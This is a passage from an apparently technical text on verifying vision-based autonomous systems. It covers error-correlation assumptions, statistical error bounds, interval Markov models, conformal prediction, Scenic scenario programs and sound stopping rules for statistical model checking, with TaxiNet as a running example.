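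The test images also have to represent the conditions of use. Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the images are independent draws from the distribution that the aircraft will meet in operation, and that this distribution never changes. A table that pools bright and dark images is accurate for neither condition, so Watson and colleagues make separate counts for each lighting condition. In the slides for a 2023 talk, *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu responds to the concern that the data may not be representative by saying that this is an average-case analysis, and that a system should be safe at least in the average case. That is a reasonable minimum, but it means that a low computed probability is much weaker evidence that a system is safe than a high one is that it is unsafe.

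The TaxiNet model also simplifies by treating position and heading errors as independent. It has a separate table for each and multiplies their probabilities, although glare or a dark taxiway could plausibly spoil both estimates at once. If the errors were independent across the test set, the network would get both bands right on 0.6239 × 0.6999 = 44% of images. The two accuracy figures alone allow anything from 32%, if the errors overlap as little as possible, to 62%, if they overlap as much as possible.

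The separate heading table also gives an aircraft on the centreline the same heading-error frequencies as one at the edge of the taxiway, but researchers who mapped TaxiNet's errors found them concentrated at particular combinations of position and heading. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that a joint table would be more precise. It would have 15 × 15 = 225 entries instead of 25 + 9 = 34, so the same images would be spread over far more entries, and the estimates for rarely photographed states would be poor.

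### Errors in successive frames

The Markov chain also treats errors in successive frames as independent given the true state, the assumption most likely to distort the result.

Suppose that three misreadings in a row cause a failure, and that each has probability 0.1. If they are independent, the failure probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. If they are fully correlated, so that one misreading guarantees the next two, it is 0.1, a hundred times higher. Partial correlation is enough to do damage. Say that the sun is low in one run out of ten, that the network then misreads 55% of frames, and that it misreads 5% of frames in all other runs. The average error rate is still 0.1. The probability of three misreadings in a row is now

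0.1 × 0.55³ + 0.9 × 0.05³ = 0.017,

or 17 times the figure under independence.

The published TaxiNet counts provide a similar example. Suppose the aircraft starts centred and straight, and the network always reports its position correctly. If the network misreports the heading as "pointing left", the controller turns right, which leaves the aircraft on the right and pointing right. If the network reports "pointing left" again, the reported state is that of an aircraft returning to the centreline, so the controller holds the course and the aircraft moves to the far right. A third such report takes it off the taxiway. If errors are independent between frames, this sequence has probability 0.304 × 0.107 × 0.107 = 0.35%. But some feature of the scene might make the network report "pointing left" whatever the aircraft does. The same counts are compatible with a probability as high as 10.7%, about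 thirty times as much.

Assuming that errors are independent can also make a system look worse than it is. The car that starts at speed 10 needs ten suitable labels in a row, which is why its chance of stopping came out at 9%. If the network gave the same label in all ten frames, the car would stop whenever that label was "pedestrian", which is 67% of the time. The independence assumption can therefore overestimate or underestimate safety, and the confusion matrix alone doesn't show which. Collecting more single images doesn't help, because a confusion matrix contains no information about the order in which errors occur.

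The run-time check has the same weakness. About 17.9% of images fail it, so if the system allows three attempts and each fails independently, the probability of three failures is 0.179³, or 0.6% per step. Păsăreanu and colleagues describe the calculated probability of an abort as very small. But a second image taken moments later in the same glare will probably fail too, and in the worst case, where all three attempts always fail together, the probability is 17.9%.

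Simulations support the concern about runs of errors. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes tests of a simulated car that uses an imperfect detector to follow another vehicle. Collisions became rarer as the detection rate rose to about 75%, after which the success rate levelled off. Even with a low detection rate, the car could avoid a collision if each gap in detection was short enough. A confusion matrix would have the same entry for a detector that misses the vehicle in every fourth frame and one that misses it for a continuous quarter of the trip.

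Safety engineers face this problem when they have to argue that a car is fit for the road. *The missing link* (2021) uses the example of a left turn in front of oncoming traffic. One badly placed detection does little harm, but several in a row can give a wrong estimate of the other car's speed and lead to a dangerous turn. The hazard therefore arises from a sequence of frames, although the perception component processes each frame separately. The proposed safety argument needs a *linking expression*, a formula that bounds the probability of a bad sequence in terms of the probabilities of bad frames, and this formula may differ between driving conditions. Multiplying the frame probabilities, as the Markov chain does, assumes one such formula without evidence for it. The difficulty remains in later work such as *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026), which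 bounds how often a robot can travel safely despite missed detections and calls correlation in the observations "the key technical concern".

Counting whole runs instead of frames avoids the assumption. *Perceive With Confidence* (2024) does this for a robot that navigates among obstacles. The method calibrates the perception system on a sample of environments and bounds the probability that, in a new environment, the system mistakes an obstacle for free space at any time during the run. Errors within a run may then depend on each other in any way. The method needs more data, since a thousand frames from one room count as a single observation. The bound also counts every such error, including those from which the robot would have recovered, whereas the Markov chain accounts for recoveries.

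### Counts as exact probabilities

PRISM treats each fraction in the table as the true probability, whether it comes from seven thousand images or from seven. TaxiNet never reported "pointing right" for any of the 2,101 left-pointing aircraft, so the heading table gives that mistake a probability of zero and the model treats it as impossible. But if the true rate were 0.14%, a test set of that size would still contain no such mistake about 5% of the time. The computed failure probability therefore omits every sequence of events that includes this mistake, however many steps the analysis covers.

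The sampling error in the other cells also carries over into the result, and the single number that PRISM returns doesn't show how large that error is. Păsăreanu and colleagues, aware of this, also computed confidence intervals for short runs. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) replaces every transition probability in the model with an interval.

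## Perception models with statistical error bounds

Suppose a test set contains 20 images of an aircraft on the far right pointing right, and the network misreads two of them. The table then gives an error rate of 10%, but two errors in 20 images rule out neither a true rate of 2% nor one of 30%. If the true rate were 2%, a sample of 20 would contain two or more errors about 6% of the time, and if it were 30%, the sample would contain two or fewer about 3.5% of the time.

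A *Clopper–Pearson interval* gives bounds on the true error rate. For two errors in 20 images, it runs from 1.2% to 31.7%. The upper end is the error rate at which the chance of two or fewer errors is 2.5%, and the lower end is the rate at which the chance of two or more is 2.5%. Over repeated use, at least 95% of such intervals contain the true rate. With 200 errors in 2,000 images, the interval narrows to between 8.7% and 11.4%. With no errors in 20 images, it runs from zero to 16.8%, so a mistake that is absent from the test set is still treated as possible.

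The width of the interval matters because uncertainty in the error rate compounds over repeated passes through the loop. In the earlier example of three independent misreadings in a row, an error rate of 10% gave a failure probability of 0.1%. The lower and upper ends of the interval give failure probabilities of 0.0002% and 3.2%.

A 15-by-15 table has 225 entries, and a guarantee about the whole system requires every entry's interval to be correct. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* uses the *union bound*, which says that the chance of at least one interval being wrong is at most the sum of the individual chances. To be 95% confident in the whole table, each entry may be wrong with probability at most 0.05/225, or about 0.02%. At that level, the interval for two errors in 20 images runs from 0.08% to 52%. The union bound is pessimistic here because entries in the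 same row come from the same images, but it holds however the entries are related.

### Interval Markov decision processes

An *interval Markov decision process* is a Markov decision process that gives a range for each transition probability instead of a single value. A model checker looking for the worst case now has to settle the open choices and also pick the worst probabilities that the ranges allow. Suppose that the network can produce three kinds of report in some state:

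| Report | Allowed probability | Chance of failure afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| correct | 85% to 97% | 1% |
| slightly wrong | 2% to 12% | 10% |
| badly wrong | 0% to 5% | 50% |

In the worst case, the badly wrong report has its maximum probability of 5%. The slightly wrong report can then have a probability of at most 10%, because the correct report has a probability of at least 85%. The failure probability is therefore 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 0.1 + 0.85 × 0.01 = 4.35%. In the best case, it is 1.27%. The checker repeats this calculation for every state, working backwards from the end of the run.

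*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* builds such a model from a known controller, known equations of motion and a set of observations with known true states:

1. Cut the state space into small tiles and the possible estimates into bins.
2. For each tile, count how often the estimates fall into each bin, and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for each bin.
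3. For each pair of tile and bin, run the controller and the dynamics from the corners, and list every tile the system might enter next. If there are several, the choice between them is open.

The last step fixes a weakness of the TaxiNet model, in which every aircraft in a band moves to the same next band. Checking only the corners could still miss a command that a neural controller gives in the middle of a tile but at none of its corners. In tests, the model covered all the real trajectories, but it had about five times as many transitions as the real system showed.

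The intervals do not solve the problem of clustered errors, because the model still treats each observation as an independent draw given the surroundings. The probabilities may vary within their intervals from step to step, but if a low sun raised the error rate from 10% to 55% for a whole run, the rate would be well outside any interval computed from a large mixed test set.

### The nested guarantee

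Write 1 − β for the lowest success probability that the model checker finds. The guarantee then has one probability inside another:

Pr over data sets [ Pr over runs (the run succeeds) ≥ 1 − β ] ≥ 1 − α.

The inner probability concerns the machine, while the outer probability, or confidence level, concerns the images engineers used to build the model. If 100 teams each collected their own images and computed their own β with α = 0.05, on average at least 95 would get a bound that holds for the real system, and the other teams' bounds might be wrong by any amount.

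The published algorithm does not fully meet this guarantee. It divides α among the bins of each tile but not among the tiles, so with 576 tiles and α = 0.05, up to 29 tiles on average could have a wrong interval. It also computes intervals only for bins that occur in the data, which leaves out mistakes that have not yet been observed. Dividing α over every entry, as *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* does, would fix both problems but widen the intervals.

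A second calculation tests whether the model still fits when the system moves to a new environment. The engineers collect new runs there. For each tile, they start from a prior that treats all distributions over the bins as equally likely and update it with the new counts. They then draw many distributions from the updated belief and record the share that falls inside the old intervals. This share, 1 − γ, is a Bayesian degree of belief based on one data set and a prior, whereas 1 − α is how often a procedure succeeds over many data sets. The engineers can then claim, with belief 1 − γ, that the system succeeds in the new environment with probability at least 1 − β. This claim does not depend on α, because if the new error rates lie inside the intervals, it does not matter whether the old ones did.

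That claim requires every tile to fit at the same time. The researchers instead report the median over tiles, because a few tiles with little data would otherwise lower the figure. But the beliefs about separate tiles are independent, so the belief that all of them fit is the product of the individual beliefs. Even if the belief for each of 576 tiles were 99%, the product would be 0.3%. The median can therefore serve as a warning, but not as the γ that the theorem requires.

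It worked as an alarm for large changes in a synthetic task, where an agent must reach a waypoint within 100 steps without hitting a barrier, using noisy estimates of the waypoint's position. Four data sets from the unchanged environment scored between 0.65 and 0.78, and ten from environments with biased estimates all scored zero, but the success rate in those ten had already fallen to 51% or lower. The comparison left out smaller shifts because the researchers could not classify them conclusively, so it remains unclear how early it would detect a change.

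The safety bound for the same task was loose. With 200 estimates for each of the 576 tiles and α = 0.05, the guaranteed success probability from the starting corner was 0.69, although the agent succeeded in every test run. A separate comparison of tile sizes gives 0.9998 for the same tiles and α, which is hard to reconcile with 0.69. Building the model took about two minutes on a laptop.

The other case study is mountain car, a standard control problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth between two hills to get over the higher one. A vision network estimates the car's position from noisy pictures. The model had 1,008 tiles with 100 images each and took about five minutes to build. The guaranteed probability of reaching the top within 200 steps was 0.9991, but this is for starting points where the car is already well up the slope and moving at or near top speed. From one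 of these points, the car needs only about four steps to reach the top, so the figure is weak evidence about the full climb.

### Conformal prediction for each region

Conformal prediction bounds a new measurement by its rank among earlier ones. If engineers record the largest perception error in each of 99 runs, and the next run comes from the same source, its largest error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest recorded value. In general, for N earlier runs and an error distribution of any shape, the bound at level 1 − α is the kth smallest recorded value, where k is (N + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.

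The method requires the runs to be *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint probability. Independent runs under the same conditions are exchangeable, but successive frames of one run generally are not, nor are 99 runs at noon followed by one at dusk. A new controller can also break exchangeability, because it takes the vehicle to different places. The error rates in an interval model remain valid after such a change if the tiles are small enough that the position within a tile does not matter.

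One way to cover a run of T steps is to compute a separate bound for each step at level 1 − α/T and combine them by the union bound. For 90 steps and 95% overall, each step's bound must hold with 99.94% probability, and a finite bound requires at least 1,799 runs. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, divide the state space instead, because they noticed that perception error often depends more on where the vehicle is than on how long it has been running. For each region, they take the largest error from the part of each run inside it and apply conformal prediction to these values. As in the whole-run counts described earlier, errors within a run may depend on each other in any way. A genetic algorithm chooses the region boundaries and how to divide the permitted 5% failure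 probability among the regions.

*Reachability analysis* then computes, for each time step, a set containing every state the system could be in if the perception error stays within the bound for the current region. A run can leave these sets only if its error exceeds a bound, so it stays inside them throughout with probability at least 95%. If none of the sets touches a wall, the car avoids the walls with at least that probability.

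This guarantee has one level, while the interval model has two. The 95% is an average over both the calibration runs and the new run, so the true figure may be slightly lower for a particular calibration set. Conformal prediction also needs many runs to certify that failures are rare. A level of 99.99% requires at least 9,999 runs, even with a single region. Like those whole-run counts, conformal prediction does not account for recovery after a large error.

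Both case studies used 4,000 runs, half for setting the bounds and half for testing them, with a target of 95%. Mountain car ran for 90 steps on blurred images. The other system was a one-tenth-scale racing car that took a corner in 50 steps, guided by a laser scanner. Geng and colleagues compared their regions with an earlier method that optimises one bound per time step:

| Task and method | Total size of reachable sets | Test runs within the bounds | Verification time |
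|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car, 2 regions | 9.85 | 95.1% | 116 hours |
| Mountain car, 7 regions | 4.36 | 95.2% | 256 hours |
| Mountain car, bounds by time step | 5.51 | 94.2% | 48 hours |
| Racing car, 9 regions | 2.46 m² | 97.5% | 213 hours |
| Racing car, bounds by time step | 2.47 m² | 94.6% | 196 hours |

For mountain car, using seven regions shrank the sets by a fifth but took five times as long, because a set that straddles two regions has to be followed separately in each. The gain was small for the racing car, whose minimum distance from the walls was 20.95 cm with the regional bounds and 19.99 cm with the best time-based bounds.

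Most of the time spent analyzing the racing car is due to its controller, which always steers fully left or fully right. When the analysis cannot determine which, it has to follow both branches. Merging similar branches saves time but makes the sets larger. With at most 25 branches, the analysis took 49 hours and guaranteed only 9 cm of clearance. With at most 100, it took 109 hours and guaranteed 20.95 cm, the same as with the 300 branches used for the table.

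### Generated images in place of a camera

Conformal bounds describe the perception network's errors without modelling the images. Akinwande and colleagues model the images with the kind of generator described earlier, so that a verifier can propagate a set of states through the generator, the perception network, the controller and the braking dynamics. They study a car that must stop before reaching a stationary obstacle, from any distance up to 60 metres and any speed up to 30 metres per second.

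Earlier work used generators that take random numbers as an extra input. These numbers have no physical meaning, so a proof that covers a range of them does not correspond to any known range of conditions. For colour images, Akinwande and colleagues therefore trained a generator whose only extra input is the height of the sun, from 0° to 90°, using 150 drives in CARLA, a driving simulator. It has about 29,000 parameters, compared with 3.9 million in the older colour generator, but it reproduced unseen frames better, scoring 0.82 to the older one's 0.49 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical.

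The verifier treats each of the 10,000 starting regions separately. It simulates thousands of runs from the region and looks for a collision. If it finds none, it computes bounds on all the states the car can reach. If the bounds are too loose, it splits the region into smaller pieces, analyses several steps together, or works backwards from a collision to show that no state within the bounds can lead to one.

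The procedure settled every region in the greyscale version, whereas the previous best method had left 38% undecided. For colour images, it has so far proved 4,677 regions safe and found failures in 3,498, using 550 GPU hours. It has not yet analysed 1,822 of the remaining 1,825, and finishing would take an estimated 3,600 GPU hours in total. The original benchmark's perception network is more complex than the one used for the colour result and much slower to verify.

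Failures in 35% of the regions do not imply a 35% failure probability, because the analysis uses no distribution over starting points. In many of these regions, the car starts too close to the obstacle to stop in time. Full braking slows it at 7.93 m/s², so it needs 57 metres to stop from 30 m/s. By the same formula, it would hit the obstacle from nearly a third of the starting area even with perfect perception.

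The guarantee for the regions proved safe also involves no probability. It holds for every height of the sun, even if the sun jumps from the horizon to the zenith between two frames. It therefore still holds however changes in sunlight cause errors to cluster. The guarantee does not cover rain, a dirty lens or other traffic, because the generator has no input for them.

The proof applies to a real camera if, for each state of the car, the generator can produce every picture the camera might take. Generated frames are visibly different from the simulator's, so this condition does not strictly hold. The proof would still apply if the two kinds of picture led to the same range of commands, but an average similarity score cannot establish that. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, train for this weaker condition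 by penalising their generator whenever its image changes the controller's command. Over 20 steps, trajectories with generated images differed from the real ones by an average of at most 0.8% of the state range on three standard control tasks, and at most 4.5% on a braking task. Their generator produces exactly one picture per state, which makes the bounds on the safety margin up to 69 times narrower than with a random-input generator but means that the proof covers no variation in light.

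### What happens over longer runs

In an interval model, α does not depend on the length of the run, because the same intervals apply at every step. The bound on failure still gets worse over longer runs, since the checker can use the least favourable probabilities at each step. Suppose the estimated chance of failure is 0.1% per step and the upper end of its interval is 0.3%. Over ten steps, the estimate is 1% and the bound is 3%. Over 1,000 steps, they are 63% and 95%.

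Coarse tiles also lower the guaranteed success probability, because at each step the checker can move the system to the worst tile within reach. In the waypoint task, the guaranteed probability over 100 steps was 3.6% with tiles one unit wide and 69.5% with tiles 0.75 units wide.

A regional conformal guarantee also stays at the 95% level, without division by the number of steps. But the largest error in a long run is at least as large as the largest error in its opening part, so the bounds tend to grow with the horizon, and the reachable sets grow with them. The calibration runs must also be as long as the runs the bounds are meant to cover, because bounds from 90-step runs give no guarantee for step 91.

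When the perception model is a generator, imprecision in the analysis leaves some regions undecided instead of weakening a probability bound. Each step starts from the slightly oversized set that the previous step produced, so the excess can build up over the 238 steps that the braking problem allows. Working backwards from the collision helps because the forward and backward analyses can meet partway. In the greyscale problem, the backward analysis settled 3,774 of the 6,536 safe regions, but the last fifth of the regions still took 880 of the 1,043 GPU hours.

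### Probability bounds for a network alone

Some researchers compute probabilities for a single network rather than a closed-loop system. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability that a network's output meets a requirement, assuming the inputs follow a known normal distribution. The method divides the input space into boxes, concentrating on the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable outputs, and proves where it can that a box's outputs are all acceptable or all unacceptable. The total probability of the boxes proved acceptable is a lower bound on the probability of meeting the requirement, and one minus the total for the boxes proved unacceptable is an upper bound.

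For one of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, the method took 47 seconds to bound the probability of an acceptable output between 98.5% and 100%. An older tool took 316 seconds to bound it between 93.4% and 99.7%. The method becomes less effective as the number of inputs grows. For nine-input networks that control a rocket landing, the gap between the bounds ranged from 8 to 65 percentage points.

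These bounds need no confidence level because the input distribution is given, so there is no sampling error. No such distribution is available for camera images, and in a closed loop a fixed input distribution generally describes the inputs at only one step.

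## Scenario programs and the estimation of failure probability

A scenario program defines a probability distribution over the conditions that determine a camera image, such as the time of day, the cloud cover and the aircraft's starting position. Engineers can write this distribution, but nobody can write one over the images themselves. A simulator then renders the images and moves the vehicle. The actual perception network runs inside the simulation, so the analysis needs no table or model of the network's errors.

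An estimate of the failure probability takes five steps:

1. Write a program that puts a distribution on the starting scene and on the behaviour of everyone else in it.
2. Draw one scene at random.
3. Simulate the whole system from that scene and record the trace.
4. Check whether the trace meets the safety requirement.
5. Repeat this with independent draws, count the failures and compute an upper limit on the failure probability.

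This procedure is a form of statistical model checking. Like the whole-run counts described earlier, it makes no assumption about how errors cluster within a run. But the result applies to only one version of the system, so engineers have to run all the simulations again after retraining the network.

### A short program in Scenic

Scenic is a programming language for writing such distributions. The first version, introduced in *Scenic* (2018), covered only still scenes. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Scenic*, added cars and pedestrians that act over time. A short program for a car that has to react to sudden braking ahead could look like this:

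```
1  model scenic.domains.driving.model
2  behavior SuddenStop():
3      do FollowLaneBehavior() for Range(3, 8) seconds
4      while True:
5          take SetThrottleAction(0), SetBrakeAction(1)
6  ego = new Car with behavior SystemUnderTest()
7  lead = new Car ahead of ego by Range(10, 20), with behavior SuddenStop()
8  require (distance to intersection) > 50
9  terminate after 20 seconds
```

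- Line 1 loads a library that defines cars, lanes and basic driving behaviour. (A working version also has to name a road map.)
- Lines 2 to 5 describe the driver in front, who follows the lane for three to eight seconds and then brakes fully until the run ends.
- Line 6 creates the car under test, which Scenic calls *ego*. The line gives no position, so Scenic picks a random point on the road and faces the car in the direction of traffic. *SystemUnderTest* stands for the code that calls the car's own network and controller.
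- Line 7 puts the other car 10 to 20 metres ahead, with every distance in that range equally likely.
- Line 8 rules out scenes within 50 metres of an intersection.
- Line 9 ends the run.

The analyst checks each trace against a safety requirement that is separate from this program, for example that the gap between the cars never falls below two metres.

At every time step, Scenic computes each driver's actions, sends them to the simulator and reads back the new positions. The simulator handles all the physics, so the same program can run in more than one simulator. Programs can also combine smaller scenarios, each with a weight. In an example from Fremont and colleagues, a driver running a red light is twice as likely as either a jaywalker or a parked car. If the road has no shoulder for the parked car, Scenic drops that option, and the probabilities of the other two rise to 2/3 and 1/3.

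Early versions of Scenic treated the world as flat and every object as a box. A robot vacuum under a table counted as a collision, and a car hidden behind a building could count as visible. Vin, Kashiwa and colleagues (2023) introduced exact three-dimensional shapes and ray-traced visibility checks in *3D Environment Modeling for Falsification and Beyond with Scenic 3.0*. They tested a robot vacuum that had to clean a third of a furnished room within five minutes. With 16 toys on the floor, it failed in 11 of 25 runs (44%). This is enough to show a problem, but it gives only a rough estimate of the failure probability, with a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval of 24% to 65%.

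### How discarded scenes change the distribution

Scenic enforces the condition on line 8 by *rejection sampling*, drawing complete scenes until one meets it. As Scenic's *Scene Generation* page explains, the scenes that meet the condition keep their relative probabilities, rescaled to add up to one. For example, if a program draws x uniformly between 0 and 1 and requires x > 0.5, x is uniformly distributed between 0.5 and 1 in the resulting scenes.

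By default, objects must not overlap, must lie within the permitted area and must be visible from the car under test. Scenes that break these requirements are rejected, which can change the distribution in ways the programmer did not intend. Line 7 places the other car straight ahead, which may be off the road on a bend. Suppose half of all starting points are on straight roads, where every scene is valid, and half are on bends, where half the scenes are invalid. After rejection, two thirds of the scenes are on straight roads. A Scenic tutorial for CARLA avoids the problem by measuring the gap along the direction of the road.

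Rejection can also be slow, and if no scene meets the requirements, the program never finishes. In the experiments by Fremont and colleagues, reasonable scenarios needed at most several hundred attempts, which took a few seconds. They also made sampling at least three times faster in some cases by first ruling out positions that could not meet the requirements. For example, a car that has to run a red light before the scenario ends must start close enough to an intersection to reach it in time.

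Requirements can also apply over time, such as "the car under test must enter the intersection at some point". Scenic can check these only while the simulation runs, and it discards the whole run if one fails. This can bias an estimate of the failure rate. Suppose the car crashes before the intersection in 20 of 1,000 runs, and reaches it in the other 980 but crashes afterward in 10 of them. The requirement removes the 20 early crashes, so the failure rate appears to be 10 in 980, or about 1%, when it is really 3%. Requirements on the surroundings are safe to use, but the tested system should not be able to influence which runs are discarded.

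### How many runs a bound requires

Suppose n independent runs produce k failures. The one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit at confidence c is the failure probability p at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of exactly 1 − c:

Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 1 − c, where the sum runs from i = 0 to k

and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of n. The two-sided intervals in the previous section divide the permitted error between an upper and a lower limit. A safety claim needs only the upper limit, which can use all of it.

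With no failures, only the first term remains, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − c. Taking logarithms gives the number of clean runs needed:

n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p).

To show with 99.9% confidence that the failure probability is at most 0.001, engineers need 6,905 runs without a failure, since ln(0.001) / ln(0.999) ≈ 6,904.3. To show with 95% confidence that it is at most one in a million, they need about 3 million such runs, which would take nearly three years on one machine at 30 seconds per run.

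Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.9% multiplies the number of runs by only 2.3, while demonstrating a failure probability ten times lower requires ten times as many runs. Researchers have therefore developed sampling methods that concentrate on failures.

The number of runs also depends on the statistical method. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) compares Clopper–Pearson with the Okamoto bound, which many tools use. To estimate a probability to within one percentage point at 95% confidence, the Okamoto bound always requires 18,445 runs and Clopper–Pearson at most 9,701. Both methods are valid, unlike the textbook interval based on the normal distribution. That interval is especially misleading for safe systems because its width is zero after a series of runs without a failure, which would mean that failure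 is impossible.

All these formulas require independent runs from a fixed distribution. In *ScenicProver*, Vin and colleagues point out that Scenic's samples meet this condition and that the resulting guarantee covers only the simulated system.

### Why engineers cannot stop when the result looks good

The formulas also require the engineers to choose the number of runs without looking at the results. Suppose a team wants to show with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most 1%. Any one of these plans is valid if the team commits to it in advance:

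| Number of runs | Failures allowed |
|---|---|
| 299 | 0 |
| 473 | 1 |
| 628 | 2 |
| 773 | 3 |

Trying these tests in order raises the probability of passing a system that should fail. Suppose a team does 299 runs, sees one failure, and extends the test to 473 runs, hoping for no more. If there is another, it continues to 628, and then to 773 if there is a third. A system that fails just over 1% of the time now has four chances to pass. It passes at the first check with probability 5.0%, and the later checks add 2.6%, 1.8% and 1.4%. The total is 10.7%, more than twice the error rate the team reports, even though it recorded every run accurately and used correct formulas.

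The guarantee can disappear entirely if there is no limit on the number of checks. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, explain this with the law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about how far a running average strays from its true value. For typical intervals around the observed average, the average will stray far enough, infinitely often, for the interval to exclude the true value. Someone who can keep checking until this happens is therefore certain to get a false result.

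This mistake is common in published software. Budde and colleagues surveyed the default settings of statistical model checkers. Ten of the tools could run until they reached a chosen precision, but only two did so with a provably sound method. One well-known tool recomputed the Clopper–Pearson interval after each run and stopped when it was narrow enough, which is unsound even though each interval would be valid at a fixed sample size. Kueffner and colleagues found a similar error in most earlier algorithms for learning the probabilities in a Markov decision process. These algorithms collect data, compute intervals and repeat until the answer is precise enough, but they don't adjust the confidence level for the repeated rounds.

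The simplest remedy is to fix the number of runs in advance, as ScenicProver does. A team that wants to check its results four times can instead divide the permitted 5% error into four parts of 1.25%. The first check then requires 437 clean runs instead of 299. A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals that, with the stated confidence, are all correct at once, however long the series continues. It lets the team check its results after every run and stop at any time. In tests by Kueffner and colleagues, a tool based on confidence sequences needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous best software for Markov decision processes, though part of that gain came from other improvements to the algorithm.

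### Searching for failures in TaxiNet

Engineers often simulate for a different purpose, to find failures and fix them. *VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) presents a toolkit for this kind of search, called falsification. The toolkit draws scenes from a program, simulates them and scores each trace by its *robustness*, the margin by which the system met or violated the requirement. If an aircraft has to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline and strays by at most 1.2, its robustness is 0.3. If it strays by as much as 4 metres, its robustness is −2.5. A search algorithm can use these scores to choose which scenes to try next.

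*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* applied VerifAI to TaxiNet in the X-Plane flight simulator. The Scenic program drew the time of day uniformly between 6 am and 6 pm. It made two thirds of the scenes dry and gave the others rain with matching clouds. The aircraft started up to 8 metres from the centreline, up to 30 degrees off course and anywhere along 2,000 metres of runway. Many starting points were more than the permitted 1.5 metres from the centreline, so the aircraft had ten seconds to get within that limit and then had to stay there for the rest of the 30-second run.

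In more than 4,000 random runs, TaxiNet met this requirement only 55.2% of the time, and in 9.1% of runs the aircraft left the runway altogether. The researchers then looked for the causes by plotting robustness against each variable:

- **Dim light.** The network consistently failed in the early morning.
- **A runway intersection.** About 1,450 metres along, another runway crosses the first and interrupts its markings. Aircraft that started near this point veered off completely.
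- **The aircraft's own shadow.** Performance was erratic on clear afternoons, even though the images were bright. The researchers noticed that the shadow enters the picture shortly after noon, so they repeated the test with shadows switched off in the simulator. The erratic results disappeared.

They also repeated the failed runs using the true position and heading instead of the network's estimates. The aircraft met the requirement every time, which showed that the controller had not caused the failures.

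Next, they retrained the network on new images from the simulator, keeping the size of the training set the same:

| Version of TaxiNet | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on randomly drawn scenes | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on evenly spaced scenes | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with extra scenes from the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

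The last version did better than the other two retrained versions at the intersection but worse along the rest of the runway. Adding images to an existing training set worked less well. Training the 82% network further with extra images of the intersection lowered its success rate to 73%, while the same number of ordinary images raised it to 85%. The best version still failed about one run in seven.

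### Why a search does not give a probability

The 4,000 random runs revealed failures, and because they were drawn at random from a fixed program, they also support an estimate of the failure probability. At 95% confidence, the original network's failure probability is at most about 46% for that program's mix of weather and starting positions. The bound depends on that mix, and a third of the runs were rainy only because the program was written that way.

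Later in the same study, the researchers tested the network that had scored 82% using *cross-entropy sampling*, which gradually shifts the distribution towards scenes that cause failures. After about 1,200 runs, the sampler had found the intersection without any help. It was placing the aircraft between 1,400 and 1,600 metres along the runway 79% of the time, compared with 10% in the original program.

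The share of failures in such a search is not an estimate of the failure probability. Suppose the aircraft fails in 90% of runs that start near the intersection and 10% of the others. Under the original program, 10% of runs start near the intersection, so the failure probability is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%. Under the shifted distribution, 79% start there, so 0.79 × 0.9 + 0.21 × 0.1 = 73% of runs fail. Recovering the 18% from these runs requires weighting each one to undo the shift.

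A search that finds no failures is also hard to interpret. After 6,905 random runs without a failure, the Clopper–Pearson formula gives an upper limit of 0.001 on the failure probability. It gives no valid limit if an optimiser chose the runs, because each choice depended on earlier results. Evenly spaced test points cover the range of conditions well, but the formula does not apply to them either because they are not independent draws.

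### Where scenarios come from

A hand-written Scenic program always defines a distribution, so it can be used to estimate a failure probability. The main difficulty is justifying the numbers that define the distribution. The driving benchmark *ScenicRules* (2026), for example, specifies target speeds and braking forces as ranges in its Scenic programs. A range lets one program cover many situations, but unless someone has measured how often each value occurs, the resulting failure probability applies only to a hypothetical population of drivers.

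People who write scenarios by hand also overlook cases. Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta, in *System-level simulation-based verification of Autonomous Driving Systems with the VIVAS framework*, generate scenarios systematically from a simplified model of the traffic and the car. The user specifies which combinations of events the tests should cover, such as different sequences of lane changes by nearby cars. For each combination, the software has a model checker try to prove that it can never happen. If the combination is possible, the model checker returns a counterexample, a step-by-step description of the desired scenario. The software then fills in the details, for instance by turning "dusk" into an exact time between 16:00 and 22:00, and runs the result in CARLA.

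A monitor checks whether the car met the requirement and whether the planned scenario took place. The second check is useful because the simplified model may be wrong about how the cars will move. A crash during a planned lane change is a relevant failure, whereas a crash in a run where the lane change never happened suggests that the model needs improvement.

This method gives good coverage but no overall failure probability. It generates a common lane change and a rare one once each, so if 5 scenarios out of 100 end in a crash, the failure probability could be far above or below 5%. Engineers can estimate the failure probability within a single scenario if the software draws the details at random from a justified distribution. VIVAS can do this with distributions from experts or past data, but it can also choose the details with an optimiser, and then the earlier objection to searches applies.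 To combine the estimates for each scenario into an overall probability, engineers would still need to know how often each scenario occurs.

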